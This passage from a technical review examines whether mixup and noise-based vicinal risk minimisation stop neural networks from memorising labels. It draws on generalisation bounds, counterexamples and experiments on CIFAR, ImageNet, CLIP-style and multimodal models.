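$$\sup_f\,[R(f)-R_\nu(f)]\le4\,\Omega_\nu+\sqrt{\frac{32\,\big(\ln N-\ln(\delta/2)\big)}{n}}.$$

The mismatch term $\Omega_\nu$ is the largest value of $R(f)-R^\sigma(f)$, the loss on the true distribution minus the loss on its smoothed version. The capacity term depends on $N$, roughly the number of functions in a cover. A cover is a set that contains, for every function in the class, a function with similar losses on the sample. Chao Zhang and colleagues also take the maximum in $\Omega_\nu$ over a cover instead of the whole class.

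The mismatch is negative if every function in the cover has a higher loss on the smoothed distribution than on the true one. In the earlier example with points at −1 and 1, the threshold at 0 has an error of zero without noise and 2.3% at $\sigma=0.5$, a difference of −0.023. Chao Zhang and colleagues conclude that a negative $\Omega_\nu$ gives VRM a tighter bound than ERM. But the proof holds only when the whole bound is positive, so a negative mismatch can at most cancel the capacity term.

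A smaller gap also does not guarantee a better model. If smoothing raised the loss of every function by 0.1, the mismatch would be −0.1, but VRM would still choose the same function. To improve predictions, smoothing has to raise the loss of bad functions more than that of good ones.

For an overparameterised network, both terms are a problem. Noisy photographs hardly ever resemble clean ones, so a class that can fit anything contains a function that is right on nearly all the noisy photographs and wrong on all the clean ones. That function's mismatch is close to 1. A cover is unlikely to avoid this, because it must also contain a close match for that function.

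The capacity term is no better. On $n$ examples, a class that can fit any labels can produce $2^n$ patterns of right and wrong answers. If the cover has to distinguish them all, $\ln N$ is about $0.69n$ and the capacity term is at least $\sqrt{32\times0.69}\approx4.7$ for any dataset size, while the loss is at most 1. Even if two patterns count as close when they differ on a quarter of the examples, the term is at least 2.

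The proof that smoothing does not make the class much more complex needs more than functions with limited slopes. It requires a constant $K$ such that, for any two functions $f$ and $h$ and any example $z$,

$$|\ell_\sigma(f;z)-\ell_\sigma(h;z)|\le K\,|\ell(f;z)-\ell(h;z)|.$$

If $f$ and $h$ both fit the example exactly, the right-hand side is zero, so their smoothed losses must be equal. The zigzag and the network that was flat at the data break this condition, since both fitted the labels 1, 0 and 1 exactly but had very different vicinal risks. If the condition held, VRM could not choose between interpolating networks, because they would all have the same vicinal risk.

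Chao Zhang and colleagues' treatment of mixup is even less convincing. They argue that in a large sample, mixtures fall in the gaps between neighbouring examples and so approximate $P$ well for a suitable $\alpha$. But mixup draws its pairs from the whole dataset, and more data does not bring the paired examples closer together. Suppose half the inputs are at −1 and half at 1. Half of all pairs then combine the two values, and at $\alpha=1$ their mixtures fill the empty space between −1 and 1, however large the sample is.

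### When the vicinal minimiser is wrong

In one common case, mixup changes nothing. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, considered linear regression with squared loss. A mixed example has the residual $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)r_j$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the residuals of the originals. At $\alpha=1$, averaging its square over all pairs and all $\lambda$ gives

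$$\tfrac23\,R_\delta(f)+\tfrac13\,\bar r^{\,2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average residual. If the model has an intercept, the ordinary least-squares solution already makes $\bar r$ zero, so it minimises both parts at once. Mixup and ERM then find the same function.

Hanselle and colleagues showed that this agreement can fail with a logistic model, which predicts the probability of label 1 as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}}.$$

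The dataset has four examples at $x=-1$, one labelled 1 and three labelled 0, and four at $x=1$, three labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The rates of label 1 are therefore 1/4 and 3/4. ERM matches both rates exactly with $b=0$ and $w=\ln3\approx1.099$.

Now apply mixup with $\alpha=1$. Half of the pairs have the same input twice, and their average labels are still 1/4 and 3/4, so they give no reason to change the slope. The other half combine −1 with 1. Their mixtures $u$ are spread evenly between the two, with an average label of

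$$\tfrac12+\tfrac u4.$$

The logistic curve fitted by ERM meets this straight line at 0 and 1, is above it in between, and is below it on the negative side. A slightly smaller slope brings the predictions closer to the mixed labels on both sides, so the ERM slope of $\ln3$ cannot be the mixup solution. The numerical solution is a slope of about 1.087, which lowers the predicted probability at $x=1$ from 75% to 74.8%.

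This error is tiny, but eight million examples with the same rates would give the same slope. It arises because a model with only two parameters cannot fit both the real examples and the mixtures exactly. A more flexible model could predict 75% at $x=1$ and follow the straight line in between. The error also vanishes for extreme values of $\alpha$, because a very small $\alpha$ produces almost no mixtures and a very large one puts them all near 0, where the ERM curve already matches the mixed labels.

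The error is much larger in another example by Hanselle and colleagues. The inputs −1, 0 and 1 have labels 1, 0 and 1, and the model is $b+wx^2$ with squared loss. ERM gives $x^2$, which fits all three points exactly. Halfway between −1 and 1, however, mixup creates an example at 0 with the label 1, although the training label there is 0. At $\alpha=1$, minimising the mixup loss gives $0.354+0.703x^2$. If the true rule is $x^2$, ERM recovers it from the three examples, whereas mixup predicts 0.354 at zero instead of 0.

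### When mixup also fits the original examples

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, asked when a classifier that minimises the mixup loss also predicts the original training labels correctly. They studied models flexible enough that their form doesn't limit what they can fit, so only the mixed labels can make these two goals conflict.

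Their counterexample has inputs 0, 1 and 2, labelled class 1, class 2 and class 1. With a large $\alpha$, $\lambda$ is close to one half, so mixing inputs 0 and 2 creates an artificial example very near input 1, labelled class 1 because both original inputs are. Of the nine equally likely ordered pairs, two create such an example, and only the pair that combines input 1 with itself gives the correct label, class 2. A continuous model that cannot separate input 1 from its immediate surroundings will therefore give class 1 a probability of about 2/3 at that input.

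Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units on these mixtures. It gave class 1 these probabilities:

| α | At input 0 | At input 1 (class 2) | At input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

At $\alpha=1$ the network fits all three labels. At $\alpha=32$ and $\alpha=128$ it gets the middle one wrong, and its output approaches 2/3. Other datasets of this type cause failures even at $\alpha=1$.

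Whether this is a failure depends on whether the middle label is correct. Apart from their names and position, these are the same three points that the small networks fitted earlier, where the middle label was assumed to be wrong. Mixup has corrected the label if it is wrong, but has replaced a fact with an assumption if it is right. The three examples don't show which has happened.

The conflict disappears if no training input lies on a line segment between two others, at least one of which belongs to a different class from it. For finite datasets that meet this condition, Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the best mixup classifier is continuous at every original example and gives each one its own label with certainty. Without the condition, a model can still fit the original labels if its output can jump at single points, but a ReLU network's output cannot.

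High-dimensional images rarely line up in this way. Chidambaram and colleagues generated one pass of mixtures from a fifth of CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the mixtures and training images of other classes. The smallest was 17.7 on their pixel scale, which is more than far enough for a deep network to change its output between the two. They also trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 50 passes. Even at $\alpha=1024$, where almost every mixture is close to an equal blend, its accuracy on the original training images was within one percentage point of ERM's.

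This is surprising because mixup hardly ever trains the network on an original image. When pairs are random, only about one image in the dataset is paired with itself on each pass. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the midpoints of six or more randomly drawn points almost always determine the points themselves, so the mixed images contain the information needed to identify the originals. They did not explain how ordinary training extracts that information so quickly.

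The same analysis shows how mixup's assumption can help. If an input lies only on lines between one class and others, and is always nearer to that class, the best mixup classifier assigns it to that class. The boundary can therefore run halfway between the classes and follow the shape of the data. On two interlocking half-moons of points, a network with 500 hidden units learned an almost straight boundary under ERM and a curved one under mixup. But for linear classifiers on Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples, mixup and ERM lead to the same boundary with high probability.

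### Mixing inside the network

One remedy for unrealistic mixed photographs is to mix something other than pixels. Manifold mixup averages the outputs of a hidden layer for two examples and passes the average through the rest of the network. In *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space*, Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2021) used a separate variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. They averaged the codes of two images, turned the result back into an image and trained a classifier on it. Their premise is that averaging codes makes more sense than averaging pixels. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, their classifiers were more accurate on corrupted test images and gave more reliable probabilities than those trained with ordinary or manifold mixup. The autoencoder can introduce errors of its own, since it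 learns from the same finite dataset.

El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, gave a probabilistic account in which the network processes the two original inputs separately and mixup combines its predictions:

$$\tilde p(y)\propto p(y\mid x_i)^{\lambda}\,p(y\mid x_j)^{1-\lambda}.$$

For classification, this is the same as averaging the logits. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for the other, $\lambda=0.7$ produces a combined probability of 0.71. Ordinary mixup is a special case for linear models, where averaging the inputs also averages the logits. Manifold mixup is a special case of a version that combines probability distributions over a hidden layer. On seven of eight regression datasets, one of the probabilistic variants assigned the highest likelihood to the test data.

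For a nonlinear network, the version that combines final predictions departs from VRM because the network never processes a mixed input, so the training objective again depends only on its outputs at the $n$ training inputs. This version can discourage overconfident predictions, but like ERM, it puts no direct constraint on the network's outputs between those inputs. The hidden-layer version does constrain them, though only for the layers after the mixing.

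### Training on mixtures for too long

A model may never learn the errors in its artificial labels if training stops while the loss is still well above its minimum. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes through the data, much longer than usual, with no augmentation other than mixup. For each training length, they trained ten networks from different random starts and measured test accuracy at the pass with the lowest training loss.

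With the full dataset, the test accuracy of the mixup networks started to fall after about 200 passes and kept falling, even though their training loss was still improving. The test accuracy of the ERM networks did not decline in this way, but mixup did better for roughly the first 400 passes. The decline came earlier with only 30% of the data, and it also appeared on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Random crops and flips only delayed it, and networks trained with them on 10% of CIFAR-10 for up to 7,000 passes eventually got worse too. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues had trained their CIFAR networks for 200 passes, with a falling learning rate, so they probably would not have seen the effect.

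Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong artificial labels. If the true rule is $x^2$, a mixture of $x_i$ and $x_j$ has a label that is too high by exactly

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

This is why mixup overestimated the value at zero in the three-point regression. In classification, a blend of examples from two classes may look most like a third class, which the mixed label does not include. The artificial labels are correct everywhere only if the true class probabilities change linearly between examples. Liu and colleagues call these errors label noise, but part of the error is systematic, and averaging over more mixtures would not remove that part.

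Networks tend to learn the correct pattern before they fit wrong labels, which would explain why mixup helps at first and hurts later. Liu and colleagues worked this out for a regression model with a frozen first layer. In the simplest case, their bound on the excess error has the form

$$a\,s^2+b\,(1-s)^2,$$

where $s$ falls from 1 towards 0 during training. The $a$ part is what the model has yet to learn of the true rule, and the $b$ part is what it has absorbed from the wrong labels. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the bound starts at 1, falls to 0.33 when $s=1/3$, and rises to 0.5 by the end. An upper limit that falls and then rises does not prove that the error itself does so. But the test error of a small two-layer network followed the same course in their simulation, and it rose sooner with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, where the artificial labels are least accurate. Mixup still beat ERM in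 that simulation.

The mixup networks never came close to memorising every mixture. CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion ordered pairs of training images, and each pair can be mixed in many proportions, while even the larger network, ResNet-50, has fewer than 30 million parameters. During training, the gradients of the mixup loss grew and then levelled off rather than shrinking to zero. Other researchers had seen a similar rise in networks trained on random labels.

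Liu and colleagues prevented the decline by switching from mixup to ERM partway through training. They had to switch late enough for the network to benefit from mixup, but before it began to fit the wrong labels. After the switch, the gradients dropped to zero almost at once, so the network had already fitted the original training images while learning from their mixtures.

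## Whether training on perturbed data stops networks memorising labels

The last premise of the case for VRM is that smoothing the data distribution discourages memorising. The most direct test is to give a network labels it can only memorise, train it with and without perturbed inputs, and count how many of those labels it fits. Experiments with ordinary labels are more common, but they mainly show whether a perturbation lowers test error, which can happen for reasons unrelated to memorising.

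### Noise and mixup on ordinary labels

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues tested Gaussian noise as one of several alternatives to mixup. They trained an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, at two strengths of weight decay. The last two columns show the test error in per cent.

| Training method | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.53 | 5.18 |
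| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05 | 5.53 | 5.04 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 6.41 | 5.86 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 7.16 | 7.24 |
| Mixed images with the label of the nearer original | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Mixup with nearby images only | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Mixup | 4.24 | 4.68 |

The weakest noise left the error unchanged in the first column and lowered it by 0.14 points in the second. That is a difference of 14 of the 10,000 test images, too few to distinguish from chance. Stronger noise raised the error in both columns, while mixup's error was almost one point lower than the better of the two ERM results.

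The earlier estimate for CIFAR-10 was that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise must reach at least 0.84 before other images' labels could outweigh an image's own. The strongest noise in this experiment was at most 0.2 on that scale, so an unrestricted model would still have memorised the labels, even though the noise was strong enough to make the real network less accurate.

Mixup's advantage also depended on mixing the labels, since most of the gain disappeared when the researchers mixed the images but kept the label of the nearer original. Mixing each image only with one of its 200 nearest neighbours gave an error of 4.98%, so the more distant mixtures helped, although they look less like real photographs. Mixup is therefore unlikely to have succeeded here by imitating the true distribution better.

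Hongyi Zhang and co-authors found that on ImageNet, mixup helped most with larger networks and longer training. It lowered the error of a 50-layer network only from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes through the data, but from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200. On recordings of spoken commands, mixup reduced the error of a large network from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of a small one from 10.3% to 11.3%. This pattern would make sense if mixup counteracts memorising, since larger networks can memorise more. But on CIFAR-100, mixup helped the smallest of three networks most, lowering its error from 25.6% to 21.1%, while the errors of the other two fell by about two points each.

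### Wrong labels in the training set

To test memorisation directly, Hongyi Zhang and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. They again trained the 18-layer network for 200 passes, and reported results for the best settings they tried for each method. A label counts as unfitted if the trained network assigns a different label to the original training image.

| Labels replaced | Method | Random labels unfitted (%) | True labels unfitted (%) | Lowest test error (%) | Final test error (%) |
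|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ERM | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 16.6 |
| 20% | Dropout | 83.6 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| 20% | Mixup | 86.3 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 50% | ERM | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18.8 | 44.6 |
| 50% | Dropout | 87.0 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| 50% | Mixup | 85.7 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| 80% | ERM | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36.5 | 73.9 |
| 80% | Dropout | 86.4 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| 80% | Mixup | 85.4 | 18.9 | 25.3 | 30.9 |

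ERM fitted more than 99% of the random labels, and mixup fitted only about 14%. Even 14% overstates how much mixup memorised. If the random draw can return the original class, a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so a network that memorised none of them would still match about 10%. The mixup networks would then have memorised roughly one wrong label in twenty.

Test error fell accordingly. With half the labels replaced, ERM ended at 44.6% and mixup at 12.7%. Stopping ERM at its best point would have helped a lot, but the final mixup network was still more accurate than the best ERM network at every level of corruption.

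The vicinities that worked best were very wide. The best $\alpha$ was 8 with 20% of the labels replaced and 32 at the higher levels, whereas Hongyi Zhang and co-authors had used 1 for ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. At $\alpha=32$, the weight $\lambda$ lies between 0.38 and 0.62 about 95% of the time, so nearly every artificial image is close to an equal blend of two photographs. Chidambaram and co-authors found that a network can still fit ordinary CIFAR-10 labels when trained with $\alpha=1024$. Hongyi Zhang and co-authors expected mixtures of correctly labelled examples to be easier to learn than mixtures involving random labels, and the results are consistent with that.

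Dropout left about as many random labels unfitted as mixup did. Dropout creates no artificial inputs and changes no labels, so a network can resist fitting wrong labels without a vicinity distribution on its inputs. Mixup fitted more of the true labels: with 80% of the labels replaced, mixup missed 19% of the true labels and dropout missed 30%. Using both methods together gave the lowest final error at that level, 24.8%.

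The mixup paper did not test Gaussian noise on training sets with deliberately wrong labels. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) did so in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, where they compared it with other remedies. Their own method, which leaves the inputs unchanged, outperformed Gaussian noise.

Their method acts on batch normalisation, a common network component. It rescales a hidden unit's outputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within each batch of training examples, then multiplies them by a learned scale. On four image datasets, networks with this component fitted more of the wrong labels than networks without it. Doan and colleagues calculated how much one training step improves the fit to an unusual example once the network has fitted the rest of the batch. Batch normalisation multiplies the improvement by about

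$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{s_B}\right)^2\left(1-\frac{1+t^2}{B}\right)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale, $s_B$ is the standard deviation before rescaling, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $t$ is how many standard deviations the unusual example lies from the batch mean. The approximation assumes that the example's input has little in common with the others. With $\gamma/s_B=1.5$, $t=5$ and $B=256$, each step has about 1.8 times the effect it would have without batch normalisation.

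Adding a penalty on $\gamma/s_B$ to the training loss reduced the share of wrong labels the network fitted from 100% to nearly zero, while the network still fitted almost all the correct ones. How much a network memorises can therefore depend heavily on a component unrelated to how its training estimates $P$.

### Memorising random labels despite augmentation

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, gave every training image a random label and trained networks with strong augmentation, which the original random-label test had left out. Each time a network received an image, the image was newly cropped at random and recoloured, and sometimes mirrored or converted to greyscale. They also used mixup. Even with mixup and these other vicinities combined, the networks memorised the whole training set, reaching 100% accuracy on the random labels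 of the original images.

The augmentation did change what the hidden layers learned. The researchers split an 18-layer network into an encoder and a final block of two layers that turned the encoder's output into a label. After training, they classified each test image by a vote among the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar encoder outputs. The table shows the percentage of test images that the vote classified correctly.

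| Training of the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

Memorising random labels without augmentation made the encoder much less useful than an untrained one. Adding augmentation made it almost as useful as an encoder trained on true labels without augmentation. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this "benign memorization". The random labels had little influence on the encoder, and the network fitted them almost entirely in its final block.

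The network's own predictions remained useless because its final block turned good features into random labels. The 76.2% comes from a vote that uses the true labels of all 50,000 training images, which someone with only the random labels would not have. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore treat benign memorisation as a way to explain learning from noisy labels rather than as a general definition of memorisation.

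Squared loss, which Anagnostidis and co-authors used, helps explain how a network can learn useful features and memorise wrong labels at the same time. As with Gaussian noise, the average loss over altered copies of an image is the squared error of their average output plus the variance of their outputs. With a label of 1 and outputs of 0.6 and 1.0 on two copies, each part contributes 0.04. The variance does not depend on the label, so a random label cannot distort it. To bring it to zero, the network has to give all copies of an image the same output, which means ignoring changes in position, size and colour. Features that ignore such changes are often good for recognising objects. The squared error is zero when the average output matches the label, even a wrong one, and both parts can be zero at once.

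Measurements of the encoder support this account. The researchers measured the typical distance between the encoder's outputs for two copies of the same image, as a fraction of the distance for two different images. This ratio was 0.87 before training. Training on random labels raised it to 0.99 without augmentation and lowered it to 0.68 with augmentation. Training on true labels with augmentation gave almost the same ratio, 0.69.

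### The capacity argument

Anagnostidis and colleagues explain the useful features through capacity, which they define as the largest number of examples a network can learn to fit in a given number of training steps, however the examples are labelled. An ordinary network has the capacity for 50,000 images. But if each image has $B$ copies, the network has to fit $50{,}000B$ inputs. For large $B$ it cannot store each one separately, so it has to use the similarity between copies of the same image.

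They tested the first half of this argument by making a fixed set of copies of each image and giving every copy its own random label, so the network gained nothing by recognising two copies as the same photograph. As $B$ increased, the labels became harder to fit, until the network could not fit them within 980,000 training steps. When all copies of an image shared one random label, the encoder's usefulness increased with $B$, overtook that of the untrained encoder and then levelled off.

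The limit depends on the number of steps, so longer training might raise it. More importantly for the argument against ERM, augmentation normally gives all copies of an image the same label, so the network needs to store only 50,000 labels, however many copies it sees. Running out of capacity to store the copies separately can force the network to learn better features, but it still has enough capacity to memorise every wrong label.

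Another experiment showed that copies need to resemble the original as well as share its true class. Anagnostidis and co-authors took 1,000 training images and, in place of augmented copies of each one, used 50 different photographs from its class. With true labels, these photographs gave the network more information than ordinary augmentation did, and the vote was right 82.7% of the time instead of 69.7%. When each group of photographs shared a random label, accuracy was only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation. The vicinities were accurate, since every artificial example was a real photograph of the right class, but they did not protect the network against random labels.

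### Why the two experiments differ

In the 2017 experiment by Hongyi Zhang and co-authors, networks trained with mixup failed to fit most of the wrong labels. The networks trained by Anagnostidis and co-authors also used mixup but fitted them all, probably mainly because they trained for longer. Their training loss and encoder showed no progress for about 3,000 passes through the data, then both improved rapidly. Anyone who had stopped after 200 passes, as Zhang and co-authors did, would have concluded that the augmentation prevented memorising.

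The 2017 experiment therefore can't show whether mixup prevents memorisation or only delays it. Neither team tested mixup on partly random labels for thousands of passes. Test accuracy falls when people train with mixup for too long, which suggests that its protection may wear off, but that evidence comes from ordinary labels.

A weaker vicinity probably doesn't explain the difference. Anagnostidis and co-authors combined mixup with strong colour changes and crops as small as 8% of the image. They found that stronger augmentation made the encoder more useful.

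The share of wrong labels probably matters. When 20% to 80% of the labels are random, the remaining ones still follow a rule that the network can learn, and this rule contradicts most of the wrong labels. When every label is random, memorising is the only way to reduce the training loss. Anagnostidis and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate shares of wrong labels. As the share rose, the encoder became much less useful without augmentation but only moderately less useful with it. However, they compared the quality of the features, not how many wrong labels the networks had fitted.

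The networks also differed in how easily they could store labels near the output. The final block that Anagnostidis and co-authors added had 65,536 hidden units. With the usual 512 outputs from an 18-layer encoder, that comes to about 34 million weights, roughly three times as many as in the encoder. When they made the block too small, the network could not fit the random labels in the time available. An ordinary 18-layer network has only one small layer there, so it might need much longer to memorise the same labels, or might never do so.

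### Noise that hides the training images

Another way to look for memorisation is a membership inference attack, which uses a network's output probabilities to guess whether a given image was in its training set. A common score for the attack is the probability that it ranks a random training image above a random unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Kolomyaki and colleagues used such attacks on networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 with multiplicative noise. They multiplied each input value by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\kappa$. At $\kappa=0.5$, a pixel of value 0.4 receives noise with standard deviation 0.2, while a pixel of value 0 does not change.

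After 120 passes, the attack scored 0.782 on a network trained without noise. The score fell to 0.692 at $\kappa=0.5$, 0.585 at $\kappa=1.2$ and 0.543 at $\kappa=1.8$. Strong noise made training images hard to distinguish from unseen ones, but it also reduced accuracy. For a network with one hidden layer, accuracy on test images rose slightly at $\kappa=0.2$, then fell steadily to 49.9% at $\kappa=1.8$. A convolutional network's accuracy stayed at about 71% at $\kappa=0.2$ and fell at higher noise levels.

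Shorter training lowered the attack's score about as much as noise did. The attack scored only 0.578 on a network trained for 20 passes without noise, close to the score for 120 passes at $\kappa=1.2$. These attacks exploit differences between the network's outputs on training images and on new ones. Anything that keeps a network from fitting its training set closely tends to lower the score, so a low score is only indirect evidence that noise prevents a network from memorising labels.

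### Noise in models of images and text

CLIP models learn to match images with captions. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the two lists similar for a true pair and dissimilar for other combinations. The caption serves much like a label, and captions collected from the internet are often wrong or vague.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, adapted Feldman's definition of memorisation to these models. They measured how much better a model matched an image with its caption if that pair had been in its training set, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no memorisation. The 500 images whose captions they shuffled scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for pairs with their original captions. The model therefore memorised wrong captions more than right ones, as ordinary classifiers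 do with labels.

They then added Gaussian noise to the numbers representing each caption during training. They measured the quality of the image features by training a simple classifier on them using ImageNet.

| Noise scale | Memorisation score | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.438 | 63.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.428 | 64.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.421 | 65.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.417 | 65.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.422 | 64.8 |
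| 0.25 | 0.436 | 63.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.447 | 61.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.491 | 57.0 |
| 1.00 | 0.504 | 51.9 |

Moderate noise improved accuracy by about two points but reduced the memorisation score by only 5%. For comparison, a model trained on seven million pairs from another dataset, with no pair repeated, scored 0.425. Noise scales of 0.30 and above led to more memorisation and lower accuracy than no noise. This is the opposite of what the 2017 argument implies, although part of the rise could come from the measure. The researchers divided each score by the range of scores in the dataset, so a narrower range would also raise the average.

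Training on several captions per image had a similar effect to moderate noise. Using five human-written captions equally often lowered the score to 0.423 and raised accuracy to 64.9%. Five captions written by GPT-3.5 gave a score of 0.411 and an accuracy of 64.5%. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Jayaraman and co-authors, who hid some words in each caption. Hiding words also reduced memorisation but made the model less accurate, perhaps because captions with missing words differ too much from normal ones. These experiments used models that match captions with images, so they don't show how masked or noisy words would affect a language model trained repeatedly on the same text.

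In *MultiMem*, Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to models that match sounds, images and text. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the numbers representing one or more of these. The joint score measures how much training on an example improves the match between its sound, image and text. The separate scores measure how much that training makes the model treat altered copies of the example's image, or of its text, as more alike. Retrieval accuracy is how often the model, given a sound and an image, listed the right text among its top five choices.

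| Noise added to | Joint memorisation | Image memorisation | Text memorisation | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.332 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 36.9 |
| Text | 0.294 | 0.201 | 0.235 | 39.8 |
| Images and text | 0.271 | 0.240 | 0.251 | 42.1 |
| Sounds, images and text | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.269 | 43.1 |

Adding noise to the sounds, images and text lowered joint memorisation by a fifth and improved retrieval, but it raised memorisation of images and text when each was measured separately. With noise above 0.1, joint memorisation rose and retrieval got worse. Wang and colleagues think that too much noise destroys the connection between a sound, its image and its text, leaving the model less of a shared pattern to learn.

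Adding noise to only the 5% of examples that the model had memorised most, identified during training, reduced joint memorisation to 0.262 and raised retrieval accuracy to 43.3%. These results were about the same as with noise on the whole dataset. The same amount of noise on randomly chosen examples changed almost nothing, and on the least memorised examples it made both results slightly worse.

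Wang and co-authors conclude that the noise works by reducing memorisation, not just by restraining fitting in general. Another explanation is that it weakens the influence of bad examples. The most memorised examples were typically those whose sound, image and text did not match. Adding noise to the examples with the highest loss also helped, though less, with a memorisation score of 0.280 and retrieval accuracy of 39.9%. Without any noise, removing the most memorised examples after training and then training further on the rest gave 0.282 and 39.3%.
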